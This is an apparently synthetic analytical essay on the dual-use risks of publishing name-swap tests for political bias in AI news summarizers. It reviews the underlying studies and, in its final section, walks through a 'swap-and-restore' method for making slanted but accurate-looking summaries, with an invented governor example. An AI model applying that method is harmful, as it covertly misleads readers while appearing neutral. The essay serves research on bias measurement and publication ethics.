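# Dual-Use Risks of Publishing Methods That Expose Political Bias in AI Summaries

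## Background: slanted summaries, disinformation and the argument in outline

Some methods for finding political bias in computer-written news summaries can also, in principle, be used to produce biased summaries deliberately. Publishing such a method gives the same instructions to people who want to check summaries and people who want to slant them. Zhou and Tan, computer scientists at the University of Chicago, raised this worry about their own work in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023). They replaced one politician's name with another's in a large set of news articles and found consistent differences in the resulting summaries. In their ethics statement, they described how someone could use this finding to manipulate a summary, but they still favored publishing the work.

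The programs in that study date from 2019 and 2020, but the problem persists in newer models. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, measured political bias in the summaries that 13 more recent language models wrote from several news articles about the same event. The largest models were not the fairest. The researchers also tried several remedies, including instructions to be fair and a procedure in which a large model picks the fairest of several summaries. None of these fixed the summaries' tone toward the people and organizations in the news.

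### How a summarizer chooses what matters

A summarizer is a program that shortens a text. An extractive summarizer selects whole sentences from an article and copies them. An abstractive summarizer writes new sentences, so it also determines the wording and order, and it can add information that isn't in the article. Chatbots that summarize the news are usually abstractive.

Either kind has to pick out what is most important in an article, and no rule settles what that is. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) points out that different people may summarize the same text differently, and all of their summaries may be valid. Newsrooms make similar choices when they turn a day's events into a story. Media scholars call this framing, which *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient (more noticeable or memorable) in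 a way that favors a particular view of what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it.

A text can frame an issue without making a false statement. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When they described the programs in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred a program that would certainly save 200 people to one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When they described the same programs in terms of deaths, only 22 percent preferred the first, under which 400 people would certainly die. What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, because readers seldom supply the missing considerations themselves. But Entman cautions that a frame may not influence readers, who bring their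 own beliefs to the text.

Zhou and Tan see a strong resemblance between framing and summarization, with two reservations. In summarization, a model rather than a media outlet selects the content, and the resulting bias may not follow the usual conservative-liberal divide. The model's lack of a political motive does not by itself invalidate the comparison, since, according to Entman, people can also frame unconsciously.

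### Bias as a difference, and slant

Zhou and Tan use "bias" to mean "significant differences with respect to entity representation", meaning that the program treats two politicians differently in the same article, by more than chance would explain. This is narrower than what the word usually suggests, a departure from some correct, neutral summary. They decline to call the summaries anti-Trump. They also leave open what an ideal summary would look like, because a program that distinguishes between two presidents may just be nuanced, although this would not excuse every difference.

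Economists who study the press have reached a similar position. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) models a news outlet as a rule σ that turns raw facts *s* into a report *n*. The rule σ is biased to the right of another rule, σ′, if a reader's beliefs tend to move to the right when the outlet switches from σ′ to σ but the reader still thinks it follows σ′. In that case, σ′ is biased to the left of σ. The definition compares two rules without identifying either as neutral.

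Whether a neutral benchmark exists depends on the type of bias. Gentzkow and colleagues use "distortion" for reports that misstate the facts or needlessly suppress them. The benchmark for distortion is the truthful report, and no reader is better off with a distorted one. They use "filtering" for reports that can carry only some of the facts, as every summary does. There is generally no best rule for choosing which facts to include. A rule that always picks the facts most favorable to the right is the most useful for some decisions, a rule that favors the left is the most useful for others, and a centrist rule has "no special normative status."

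Their example is a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in 2003. In the opening paragraphs of the news reports, only Fox News mentioned that American troops had captured eight Iraqis, only the *New York Times* reported the anger of local people, and only Al Jazeera reported the civilian corpses in the hospital. Fox put the number of Iraqi dead at "at least 54" and the *Times* at "as many as 54." These statements are all compatible, but they leave very different impressions. Slant, in this sense, is a tilt for or against a person or side through selection, emphasis or wording.

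Measuring slant in a summarizer brings two further difficulties. First, the article may already be slanted, and Steen and Markert found in *Bias in News Summarization* that biases in the source text can confound an analysis of the summary. Second, measures of fairness can conflict. Huang and colleagues score a summary both on whether it gives left, right and center equal space and on whether it keeps the proportions of its sources. No summary can do well on both if the sources are three left-leaning articles and one each from the center and the right.

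### Three summaries of one article

An invented article makes the distinctions easier to see:

> Mayor Helen Brandt signed the city budget on Tuesday. It closes two of the nine public libraries and spends an extra $4 million on buses, which will reach three districts that have no public transport. The council had approved it by eight votes to five. About 200 people protested outside city hall, and the library workers' union said that 30 of its members would lose their jobs. In March the city auditor had warned that the old budget would run out of money by the fall.

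| | Summary | Compared with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Mayor Brandt signed a budget that closes two of nine libraries and extends bus services, after an auditor warned of a shortfall. The union expects 30 job losses. | Accurate; gives the main cost, the main gain and the reason |
| Slanted but true | Mayor Brandt is closing two public libraries. About 200 people protested, and the union said that 30 of its members would lose their jobs. | Accurate; omits the buses, the auditor and the council's vote |
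| False | Mayor Brandt closed all nine public libraries on Tuesday, against the vote of the council. | Wrong about the number of libraries and about the vote |

A fact-checker who had the article would reject the false summary but find no error in the slanted one. Someone could just as easily slant a summary in the mayor's favor by keeping the buses and the auditor and leaving out the libraries. Even the fair summary could draw complaints, since a reader who sided with the five dissenting council members might want it to mention the vote.

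### Misinformation, disinformation, propaganda and spin

Slant is a property of a text, but other terms in this field also describe the intentions of the people who spread it, and their usage varies. Experts consulted for *Structured expert elicitation on disinformation, misinformation, and malign influence* (Kruger, Saletta and colleagues, 2024) agreed that disinformation is deliberately false or misleading and misinformation unintentionally so. The 150 academics in *A survey of expert views on misinformation* defined misinformation as false and misleading information but disagreed about how much intention matters.

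The broader usage is more practical for summaries. In this usage, misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it, and disinformation is such content that someone spreads to deceive people. A reader who sees the false summary of the Brandt article usually cannot tell whether a program made a mistake or a campaign worker made it up. The summary is misinformation either way, and it becomes disinformation if the person who posts it knows it is false and wants others to believe it.

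The slanted summary is harder to classify, mainly because of the word "misleading." Wardle and Derakhshan (2017), in *Information disorder*, a Council of Europe report that helped to establish this vocabulary, reserve "disinformation" for false news shared to cause harm. A summary with no false statements would not qualify. The European Commission also includes misleading content if someone spreads it to deceive or for economic or political gain, so an opponent of the mayor who posted the slanted summary to mislead voters could fall under its definition. Wardle and Derakhshan use "malinformation" for genuine information spread to cause harm. But the OECD's *Facts not Fakes* illustrates this term with the exposure of private information, which is rather different from a lopsided account of a public event. The OECD adds that telling accurate claims from misleading ones is especially problematic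 in political discourse.

Propaganda may be true or false. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe it as communication that appeals to the emotions and draws attention to material beside the main point. They treat spin, a manipulative or deceptive presentation familiar from political campaigns, as one form of it. Both words imply intent, but a summarizer can produce slant that nobody intended. Ben Buchanan and colleagues at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote in *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) that disinformation campaigns combine truth and lies. A summary that is accurate in every sentence can therefore still help a campaign whose overall purpose is to deceive.

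### The ethics statement and the case against publishing

The first half of the brief ethics statement describes the misuse. Someone could take an article about Trump, replace his name with Biden's, have a program summarize the altered article, and then put Trump's name back into the summary. The result of this swap-and-restore procedure looks like an ordinary summary of the original article but has the emphasis the program gives to Biden. Zhou and Tan relate it to the "spinned" summaries of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, which come from models that an attacker has trained to favor or disfavor a chosen name. They acknowledge possible concerns about contributing to "fake news and disinformation," and cite the CSET report. As the Brandt example shows, a manipulated summary could also be slanted without being false, in which case "disinformation" may not be the right word.

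The second half gives the reasons for publishing. Zhou and Tan claim that the main benefit is better public understanding of language programs, which may lead people to deploy them more cautiously. They think this is especially important for summarization because people often portray it as a straightforward task. They expect that being able to characterize political bias will help in developing defenses against the misuse they describe. They also hope that awareness of the bias will allow an informed discussion of what summaries should include and how people should use summarizers.

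These are reasonable considerations on both sides, but the statement does not estimate the size of any of them. Nor does it spell out the argument that it is answering. That argument needs four premises:

1. An attacker can turn the method around and use it to produce slanted summaries.
2. Publication gives attackers uplift, that is, it enables them to do something beyond what they could do without it.
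3. The resulting text does harm.
4. Protection against slant and the other benefits of publication do not outweigh this harm.

If all four are true, publishing does more harm than good, and the researchers should have kept the method to themselves. The premises need different kinds of evidence, and the sections below test them in turn.

Zhou and Tan accept the first premise, since they provide the instructions themselves. They treat the harm as a possible concern but reject the claim that it outweighs the benefits. They do not discuss uplift. This omission matters because even a perfectly reversible method can be worthless to an attacker who has an easier way to get the same result.

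The premises are also questions of degree. Let *N* be the number of slanted summaries that reach readers only because of the publication, *h* the average harm that each one does, and *B* the total benefit of publishing, in the same units as the harm. The argument succeeds only if *N* × *h* is greater than *B*. Evidence that the method is reversible, that it helps attackers a little and that slanted summaries do a little harm would fall far short of showing that the paper should not have been published. If either *N* or *h* is close to zero, the product is small unless the other is extremely large. A critic of the argument does not need to prove that slanted news is harmless if this particular method adds almost none of it.

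The argument also assumes that the researchers must publish everything or nothing. Zhou and Tan released their data and code with the paper. They could have reported the bias but held back the code, or left out the paragraph that explains the misuse. So even if all four premises about full publication are true, it does not follow that publishing nothing was the best alternative.

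## The name-swap test for political bias in summaries

The simplest way to look for political bias in a summarizer is to compare its summaries of news about two politicians, but any differences may come from the articles themselves. If summaries about Trump mention impeachment more often than summaries about Biden, the reason may be the events of the time or how reporters covered them, rather than the summarizer.

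Steen and Markert showed how misleading such a comparison can be. They studied gender bias in two collections of news articles commonly used to test summarizers. Articles with mostly male words were more often about sports, and those with mostly female words were more often about family. They wrote several toy summarizers. One picked three sentences from each article at random. Another, deliberately sexist, picked the sentences with the most male words from sports articles and those with the most female words from family articles. A common measure treats a program as unbiased, with a score of zero, if men and women appear equally often in its summaries. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the random program scored 0.15 and the sexist one 0.02. After the measure was adjusted for the gender balance of the articles, the sexist program scored worse than the random one. But a third program,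 which ignored gender and just copied more sentences from sports articles than from family ones, still scored worse than the sexist program.

The name-swap test avoids this problem by changing only the name of the person the article is about. Any consistent difference between the two summaries must come from how the program responds to the name.

### How the test works

Zhou and Tan took US news articles from 2020 and 2021 and left out those that named both Trump and Biden, because swapping the names would have turned two people into one. They kept 157,648 articles that named Trump but not Biden and 85,952 that named Biden but not Trump. *Characterizing Political Bias in Automatic Summaries* (Zhou and Tan, 2023), an earlier version of the study, used somewhat larger sets of 174,307 and 93,933 articles. About 63 percent of the articles from those years that mentioned any US politician mentioned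 Trump, Biden or both.

The test has five steps:

1. Replace every form of one politician's name with the matching form of the other's, so that "Donald J. Trump" becomes "Joe R. Biden". Leave the rest of the article alone.
2. Run the original and the altered article through the same summarizer at its default settings.
3. Put the original name back into the second summary where this makes sense, so that the name itself does not count as a difference.
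4. Count some feature of each summary, such as mentions of the politician or uses of the word "administration", and divide by the summary's length. The division is necessary because the swap slightly changes how long the summaries are.
5. Compare the two figures article by article with a paired *t*-test.

For each article *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the difference between the two figures. The test statistic is

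*t* = *d̄* / (*s* / √*N*),

where *d̄* is the average difference, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *N* is the number of articles. A large *t*, positive or negative, means that chance is unlikely to explain the average difference.

Running the test in both directions helps show whether a summary changed because of the name or only because the altered article reads oddly. If oddness were the cause, putting in either name should have much the same effect. Zhou and Tan instead found that where putting Biden in raised a figure, putting Trump in lowered it or made no significant difference. To check whether the results were peculiar to these two presidents, the published study also includes Barack Obama and George W. Bush.

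Zhou and Tan tested four summarizers that were among the best of their time. PreSumm is extractive, while PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet are abstractive. The three abstractive models were trained to summarize on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles published between 2007 and 2015. Biden was vice president for most of that period and Trump held no public office, which probably explains some of the results below.

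### Scoring the similarity of two summaries

Before looking at particular features, Zhou and Tan measured how much the summaries differed overall. Their score is

similarity = 2*M* / *T*,

where *T* is the total number of words in the two summaries and *M* is the number of words that match. It runs from 0, when nothing matches, to 1, when the summaries are identical. Order matters. The algorithm finds the longest run of words that the summaries share, then searches for more shared runs on either side of it.

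Suppose that a program summarizes an article about Mayor Brandt, the invented politician from the previous section, and then a version with another mayor's name. With Brandt's name restored, the two summaries are:

> Mayor Brandt signed the budget on Tuesday.

> The Brandt administration signed the budget.

The first summary has seven words and the second has six, so *T* = 13. The longest shared run is "signed the budget", which gives three matches. Both summaries also contain "Brandt" to the left of that run, and nothing is left to match to the right. So *M* = 4, and the score is 8/13, or about 0.62.

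The score measures only wording, so "Brandt will sign the budget" and "Brandt will not sign the budget" score 10/11, or 0.91, even though they contradict each other. A low score may also come from a harmless paraphrase. It can show that a program is sensitive to a name, but a separate analysis is needed to tell whether that sensitivity is political.

PreSumm was the least sensitive of the four programs to the name swap. At least a quarter of its summary pairs were identical, which makes sense for a program that can only choose among sentences already in the article. ProphetNet, the newest and most powerful, was the most sensitive. For all four programs, putting Biden into Trump's articles changed the summaries more than putting Trump into Biden's.

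### What changed with the name

The most general finding is that all three abstractive programs mentioned Biden more often than Trump in summaries of the same articles, whether Biden replaced Trump or Trump replaced Biden. PreSumm did so when Biden replaced Trump, but showed no significant change the other way. One article described a White House effort to improve the cyber defenses of American companies. In PEGASUS's summary of the original, Biden signed a memorandum and warned that a cyberattack could lead to a "real shooting war". When the article named Trump instead, the summary mentioned no politician.

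Summaries of the Biden versions also contained the title "Vice President" more often, even in 2021, when Biden was president. When Biden's name replaced Trump's in an article about Snapchat banning Trump, PEGASUS reported the suspension of "Vice President Joe Biden's Snapchat account". This is an error rather than a difference in emphasis, and the most likely cause is the age of the training articles.

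In a subtler difference, the abstractive programs used the word "administration" more for Biden, as though he acted through a government and Trump acted alone. PreSumm did not. When Trump replaced Biden, the word became rarer only in the articles from 2021, probably because Biden had no administration to write about in 2020. In one article about a worldwide computer chip shortage, ProphetNet's original summary covered the carmakers and the government of Taiwan but did not mention that an American government bore some of the blame. With Biden's name in the article, the summary added that "the former biden administration's actions" against Chinese chip factories had made the shortage worse.

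Other differences were less consistent across programs. Three of the programs mentioned the Republican Party less often in Biden's summaries, while mentions of the Democratic Party hardly changed. PreSumm and PEGASUS named fewer other politicians alongside Biden. BART and ProphetNet used verbs such as "claim" and "allege" more often for him, which can suggest that the writer doubts what he said. With so many features, programs and directions tested, a few results will pass the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05 by chance, so the weaker ones deserve little confidence.

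Some of the differences are plainly not political. In ProphetNet's output, the words "Sally" and "Kohn" were more typical of the Trump summaries and "David" and "Frum" of the Biden summaries, whichever way the names were swapped. Both are commentators who have written for CNN. Steen and Markert found that BART and PEGASUS, after training on CNN articles, often inserted the names of CNN contributors into summaries of articles those contributors had not written. ProphetNet probably did the same, with the politician's name affecting which commentator it inserted.

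### Why articles about one politician differ most

To find out which articles produced the largest changes, Zhou and Tan separated articles whose two summaries were very similar from those whose summaries were very different, then looked for words unusually common in one group. The name of the politician in the original article was by far the strongest marker of a very different pair. "Impeachment" marked the Trump articles whose summaries changed a lot, and "infrastructure" marked the Biden ones. Words such as "police" and "covid19" were typical of articles whose summaries changed little.

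They suggest that a program's different representations of the two men emerge when an article focuses on one of them, whereas the many other perspectives in an article about the pandemic dilute the effect. A more mechanical explanation is that a larger change to the input should be expected to produce a larger change in the output. An article that names Trump once differs from its swapped version by a word or two, while a profile that names him thirty times differs in thirty places. Both explanations may be correct, and under either one the name matters most in articles where readers are most likely to want to know about the politician.

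### Direction and size

These results are not clear evidence that the programs favored Biden. Zhou and Tan decline to call the summaries anti-Trump, and their examples support that decision. Being mentioned more often helps a politician in a story about a successful vaccine but hurts him in a story about a scandal. PEGASUS summarized one article about COVID-19 in federal prisons as a list of figures. When Biden's name replaced Trump's, the summary also included an accusation that the administration had shown "callous indifference to human life". The counts of emotional words are also mixed, since PreSumm's summaries for Biden contained more positive words and more negative ones.

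The size of the differences is harder to judge because the results tables use arrows that show only the direction of each difference and its level of statistical significance. Significance depends heavily on the number of articles, because *t* grows with √*N*. With 157,648 pairs, an average difference of only about 0.005 standard deviations is significant at *p* < 0.05, and about 0.024 is enough for the highest level in the tables, *p* < 10⁻²⁰.

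A statistically significant difference can be very small. Suppose that swapping the name adds the word "administration" to 4,028 summaries, removes it from 3,854, and makes no such change to the other 149,766. The net change of 174 summaries, or roughly one in 900, would be statistically significant. The real differences may be much larger, but the arrows don't show whether they are.

Sample size also complicates a comparison in the study's earlier version, which repeated the test with the Senate leaders Mitch McConnell and Chuck Schumer and found less salient differences. Zhou and Tan attribute this to the senators' rarity in the news, and hence in the programs' training. But they had only 18,563 articles about McConnell, about a ninth as many as about Trump, so a bias of the same size would have produced a *t* only a third as large.

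A more recent study shows how a *p*-value without an effect size can mislead. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) asked four newer models to write neutral summaries of centrist reports on 1,018 political events. They measured whether each summary was closer in meaning to a left-leaning or a right-leaning outlet's article on the same event. Google's Gemini was further to the right than OpenAI's GPT (*p* < 0.001), but the gap was only 0.14 standard deviations, and most summaries by all four models were about equally close to both sides.

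### Should a summary change with the name?

Swapping names can make an article impossible as well as odd. One test article covered the January 2021 inauguration, and the swapped version gave Donald Trump facts from Biden's life, describing him as a 78-year-old whose wife and infant daughter had died in a car accident in 1972. A summarizer that has learned about both men may respond to the contradiction as well as to the name, and the test cannot separate these responses.

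Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, dealt with this by choosing their texts more carefully. They used only sentences that remained plausible and grammatical with another politician's name, which ruled out phrases such as "US President Donald Trump". They put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences and asked seven language models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative toward the person. Their measure of inconsistency is

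IC = (1/*m*) Σ *H*(*Y*ᵢ),

where *m* is the number of sentences, *Y*ᵢ is the set of answers for sentence *i* across all the names, and *H* is entropy, a measure of how mixed the answers are. A model that gave the same answer for every name would score zero. None did. The models tended to be more positive about left-wing and centrist politicians and more negative about those on the right and far right, and the larger models had the stronger biases. The task was classification rather than summarization, but the study shows that sensitivity to politicians' names did not disappear with the programs of 2019 and 2020.

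Whether a summarizer should be insensitive to names is a separate question. The case for it is that a summary stands in for an article, so the article should determine what is important, and two articles that differ only by a name should have summaries that differ only by that name. The case against it is that importance depends partly on who someone is. If a speaker collapses on stage, the summary should give the collapse more space when the speaker is the president than when he is a local official, even if the reporter used the same words.

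One can assess many of Zhou and Tan's findings without resolving this. No sensible account of newsworthiness justifies calling the president the vice president or crediting an article to a commentator who did not write it. The extra mentions of Biden are more debatable. Both men were leading national figures, so it is hard to see why the same event should be more about one than the other, but an individual article might contain a reason.

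Steen and Markert offer a more precise standard, which is that a summarizer should be faithful to the article and should not amplify its biases. They distinguish three ways to fall short. *Inclusion bias* means that a person's group affects their chance of appearing in the summary. If *p* is the probability that a member of one group appears and *q* the probability for the other, with *p* at least as large as *q*, the score is

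[*p*/(1 − *p*)] / [*q*/(1 − *q*)] − 1.

If men appear 60 percent of the time and equally prominent women 50 percent, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the score is 0.5. *Hallucination bias* means that the people the program invents, or brings in from outside the article, disproportionately belong to one group. *Representation bias* is any systematic difference between summaries of otherwise similar articles about different groups. It is the broadest of the three and does not have to harm anyone. Most of what the political name-swap test detects is representation bias.

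The researchers changed first names, pronouns and titles in 683 articles to make 20 versions of each, then gave these to seven models, including versions of BART and PEGASUS. Inclusion bias scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.04, so gender had almost no effect on whom the models mentioned. But when the models hallucinated additional people, between 81 and 94 percent of those whose gender the researchers could identify were men. One version of BART also wrote "first woman" or "first female" 23 times and "first man" only once. These results suggest, but do not prove, that the political differences have more to do with what the programs had learned about two very famous men than with a general tendency to select content by group.

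### News summaries in AI browsers

Readers today are more likely to get a summary from a chatbot or a browser button than from PreSumm or BART. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, audited the built-in summaries of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. They chose political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, center and right. A script opened each article and requested the browser's standard summary, which produced 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles. GPT-5.2 rated each article and summary for ideological bias on a five-point scale and for its stance toward each party. Because the audit compares each summary with its own article and doesn't swap names, it measures whether a browser adds or removes slant, not whether it treats two politicians alike.

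The browsers reduced bias more often than they added it. On average, 30.8 percent of the ideologically biased articles received more neutral summaries. Of the neutral articles, 94.7 percent kept a neutral summary and 5.3 percent acquired a lean to the left or the right. The reported figure for neutral articles that received biased summaries is 2.6 percent, which seems to be an average over the two directions. A typical browser toned down about 1,650 articles and gave a new slant to about 440. The summaries were also fairly accurate. The articles supported 82.8 percent of the summaries' sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent, and outright inventions made up less than 1 percent.

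Maheshwari, Taploo and KhudaBukhsh, in *NewsLensAI*, report a similar "centrist drift" in summaries of 1,500 articles, but not every study finds such moderation. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (2024) found that summaries by four language models lacked neutrality even when nobody had asked for a political slant. Huang and colleagues found that models underrepresent the center when they combine several articles. The tasks differ, and it may be easier to condense one partisan article neutrally than to balance several. A neutral summary of a partisan article is also not necessarily a good one. By Steen and Markert's standard, a summarizer should reproduce an opinionated article's opinions. A reader who sees only the toned-down version may not realize how strongly the article's author felt.

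The moderation was uneven. Of the articles favorable to Republicans, 41.2 percent received more neutral summaries, compared with 22.6 percent of those critical of Republicans. For Democrats the rates were nearly equal, at 34.9 percent for favorable articles and 33.3 percent for critical ones. Xia and colleagues also give the total number of texts with each stance, which makes it possible to compare the overall balance before and after:

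| Stance | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Republicans | 835 | 470 | 652 | 717 |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 3,371 | 3,391 | 3,569 |
| Critical texts per favorable one | 5.0 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Favorable to Democrats | 752 | 630 | 624 | 714 |
| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 1,437 | 1,599 | 1,664 |
| Critical texts per favorable one | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

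In Chrome and Comet, the balance for Republicans hardly changed, because some other articles gained a favorable tone in the summary and partly made up for the losses. Edge made the Republican balance noticeably worse. The balance for Democrats improved a little in all three browsers.

To explain the asymmetry, the researchers read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. Favorable articles tended to show support through framing, selective emphasis and one-sided quotation, which summaries easily lose. Criticism was more often part of the substance, so a summary that omitted it would have missed the article's point. This would explain why summaries weaken praise more than criticism, but the same gap should then appear for Democrats, and there is almost none. The researchers' explanation is that articles critical of Republicans were usually about the criticism, while criticism of Democrats was often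 a side theme in an article that praised Republicans, and so was easier to drop. The labels are consistent with this, since 27 percent of the articles critical of Democrats were also favorable to Republicans, but only 14 percent of those critical of Republicans were also favorable to Democrats.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only 20 articles, and Xia and colleagues say only that it accounts for the asymmetry "at least partially". Rating errors may also contribute. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human rater on 82 percent of the stances toward Republicans in a sample of 100 texts. If it mistakes a neutral article for a favorable one and then rates the summary correctly, the browser appears to have removed a bias that the article never had. Such mistakes inflate the rate most in small categories, and there were only a fifth as many articles favorable to Republicans as critical of them.

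The evidence of unequal treatment is more direct for Edge, which toned down 53 percent of right-leaning articles but 34 percent of left-leaning ones. The other two browsers treated the sides about equally. Edge usually introduces its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6 percent of its summaries of articles favorable to Republicans and 1.9 percent of those favorable to Democrats. The researchers conclude that Edge may be biased toward moderating pro-Republican content more strongly. A name-swap test could help settle the matter. If Edge toned down the same praise less often after the politicians and parties in an article were swapped, the wording of the original article could not explain the difference.

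## How a bias test can be used to produce slanted text

The first premise of the case against publishing is that an attacker can use the name-swap test to produce slanted text. Taken literally, this is true. The test restores the original name in the second summary before comparing the two. In swap-and-restore, the attacker skips the comparison and publishes the restored summary.

Zhou and Tan say only that a person could do this. They did not measure how slanted restored summaries are or show them to readers, and they cite no case of anyone using the trick. Nobody else seems to have published measurements of it either. The assessment below is therefore inferred from their example summaries and from experiments on related questions.

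### Swap-and-restore on an invented article

Suppose that a summarizer tends to name a politician called Peter Oakes more often than one called Daniel Marsh. An attacker wants to embarrass Marsh, who is the governor, and finds this article:

> Governor Daniel Marsh reopened the Easton bridge on Monday, four months late. Marsh had promised in January that the repairs would finish by June. The contractor blamed a shortage of steel. State engineers said that Marsh had approved the contract without asking for a second bid. The repairs cost $31 million, $6 million more than planned. "Easton has its bridge back," Marsh said.

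The program's ordinary summary leaves the governor out:

> The Easton bridge reopened on Monday, four months late and $6 million over budget. The contractor blamed a shortage of steel.

The attacker changes "Marsh" to "Oakes" and "Daniel" to "Peter" throughout the article and runs the program again:

> Governor Oakes reopened the Easton bridge four months late. State engineers said that Oakes had approved the contract without asking for a second bid.

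Then the attacker puts Marsh's name back:

> Governor Marsh reopened the Easton bridge four months late. State engineers said that Marsh had approved the contract without asking for a second bid.

| Text | Times it names Marsh | Times it names Oakes |
|---|---|---|
| Original article | 4 | 0 |
| Ordinary summary | 0 | 0 |
| Altered article | 0 | 4 |
| Summary of the altered article | 0 | 2 |
| Restored summary | 2 | 0 |

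The program and the published article are the same as before. The only difference is that the restored summary mentions the governor and the missing second bid and omits the steel shortage and the extra cost. The article supports every sentence of the summary, so a reader who checked one against the other would find no error and no sign of Oakes's involvement.

Anyone can carry out the last step by hand on some of Zhou and Tan's published examples. One article was about Tony Schwartz, who helped Trump write *The Art of the Deal* and later became a critic. BART's summary of the original names Trump once, in the title of the book. When Biden's name replaces Trump's in the article, the summary names Biden four times and adds that Schwartz attributes Biden's "absence of conscience and empathy to sociopathy." Putting Trump's name back gives a fluent summary that focuses more on diagnosing his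 character than the ordinary summary does. But both versions are hostile, and the hostility is Schwartz's, so it is not obvious which is fairer to the article.

### What limits the trick

On average, swap-and-restore can move a summary only as far as the program's existing bias. For a set of articles about Marsh, let *m*(Marsh) be the average number of times that the summaries name him, and *m*(Oakes) the average number of times that they name Oakes after the swap. The restored summaries name Marsh *m*(Oakes) times, so the attacker gains

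*m*(Oakes) − *m*(Marsh).

Apart from the adjustment for length, this is the average difference *d̄* that the name-swap test estimates. The attack is as strong as the bias that the test finds. If a program ignores names, the attacker gets the ordinary summary.

The program also determines the direction of the slant. In the example, an attacker can make Marsh as prominent as Oakes, or Oakes as obscure as Marsh. But someone who wants to keep Marsh out of bad news gains nothing, because ordinary summaries already tend to leave Marsh out of it and the swap would reverse that.

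An attacker can partly get around this limit by trying more names. When Zhou and Tan replaced Biden's name with those of other presidents in articles about him, BART's summaries mentioned Bush more often than they had mentioned Biden, and Obama less often. An attacker could therefore use Bush's name to make Biden more prominent and Obama's to make him less so, at least on average.

An attacker could also compare models and choose one that already leans the desired way. Huang and colleagues gave language models equal numbers of left, center and right articles. Between 44 and 54 percent of the smaller Qwen2.5 models' output leaned left, while roughly 50 to 56 percent of the Llama 3 models' output leaned right. In some model families, the lean changed with model size. This kind of lean may not depend on anyone's name, in which case swapping names would give the attacker no further advantage.

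Unequal attention to particular people is closer to what swap-and-restore requires. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) measured how much of each speaker's contribution to a European Parliament debate the summary kept and clearly attributed. All the Claude models tested favored left-of-center positions. Some of that gap may come from differences in what members of each party said, and swap-and-restore can exploit only the part that comes from the label.

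That part may be very small in newer models. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had four models summarize synthetic résumés, changing only the applicant's name among names that Americans associate with a particular race and gender. Across nearly a million summaries, the largest difference in average sentiment between the groups was about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was detectable only because the sample was so large. The factual sentences hardly varied, and most of the variation was in a final sentence that assessed the applicant's fit for the job.

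An attacker needs only one good summary, and averages can hide useful exceptions. In one pair of summaries for a chief executive's job, a classifier rated how strongly the applicant came across as someone who takes charge, giving 0.08 with one name and 0.90 with another. But Nghiem and colleagues also ran every résumé twice with the same name. Of the cases in which a new name caused an unusually large change, between 72 and 88 percent also changed unusually much on the rerun. An attacker could therefore often get an unusual summary by running the program again with the same name. The comparison with politics is imperfect, since the models had learned a great deal about Trump and Biden and nothing about these applicants.

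In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages on the positions of German and Dutch parties and asked them to explain those positions. In some runs, a label such as "Party A" replaced the party's name. When the passages were clear, hiding the name usually made little difference. The clearest effect was in the German material, where the models softened the parties' rhetoric, and hiding the name reduced this most for the far-right AfD. Someone who hid the AfD's name from the model and then restored it in the output would tend to get a more forceful statement of the party's position. That statement would also be closer to the source, so it is questionable whether this would be manipulation.

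A more practical problem is that swapping in the other politician's name can introduce details that are wrong once the original name is restored. When Biden's name replaced Trump's in one article, PEGASUS's summary mentioned "Vice President Joe Biden's Snapchat account". Restoring Trump's name would make him vice president, an office he never held. In a summary of another article that originally named Trump, BART wrote that Vice President Biden had endorsed the Republican politician Marjorie Taylor Greene. ProphetNet's summary of a column about Trump's second impeachment trial, with Biden's name swapped in, described Biden as a possible candidate for vice president. The summaries can also misidentify other people. When Trump's name replaced Biden's in an article about the 2021 inauguration, PEGASUS wrote that "first lady Michelle Obama" had read Amanda Gorman's poem, an error that restoring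 Biden's name would not correct.

An attacker can delete a wrong title in seconds, but only after reading the summary, which uses up some of the time the program saved. Pronouns cause similar trouble if the two politicians differ in gender. Besides unsuitable titles, Elbouanani and colleagues ruled out sentences that mentioned another person whose relationship with the politician was too specific. A propagandist can't be as selective, because the stories worth slanting are usually about what a politician did in office and tend to mention known allies and opponents.

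### Why it could still appeal to an attacker

The trick requires only one search-and-replace before the program runs and another afterwards, and the four programs in the study are publicly available. The study provides the procedure, and its results show which names raise or lower a politician's prominence in each program and which articles are worth trying. Zhou and Tan say that their released code also provides the sizes of the average differences.

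The result also looks like neutral machine output, and in a sense it is, because the attacker has not asked for a slanted summary or tampered with the program. Nobody will find a revealing instruction or a suspicious model. If anyone complains, the attacker can name a well-known summarizer and point to a real article that supports the text.

This cover is strongest with an extractive program, because its restored summary contains only sentences from the article and so cannot include an invented endorsement. But PreSumm, the only extractive program in the study, was also the least sensitive to names, so it offered the least slant.

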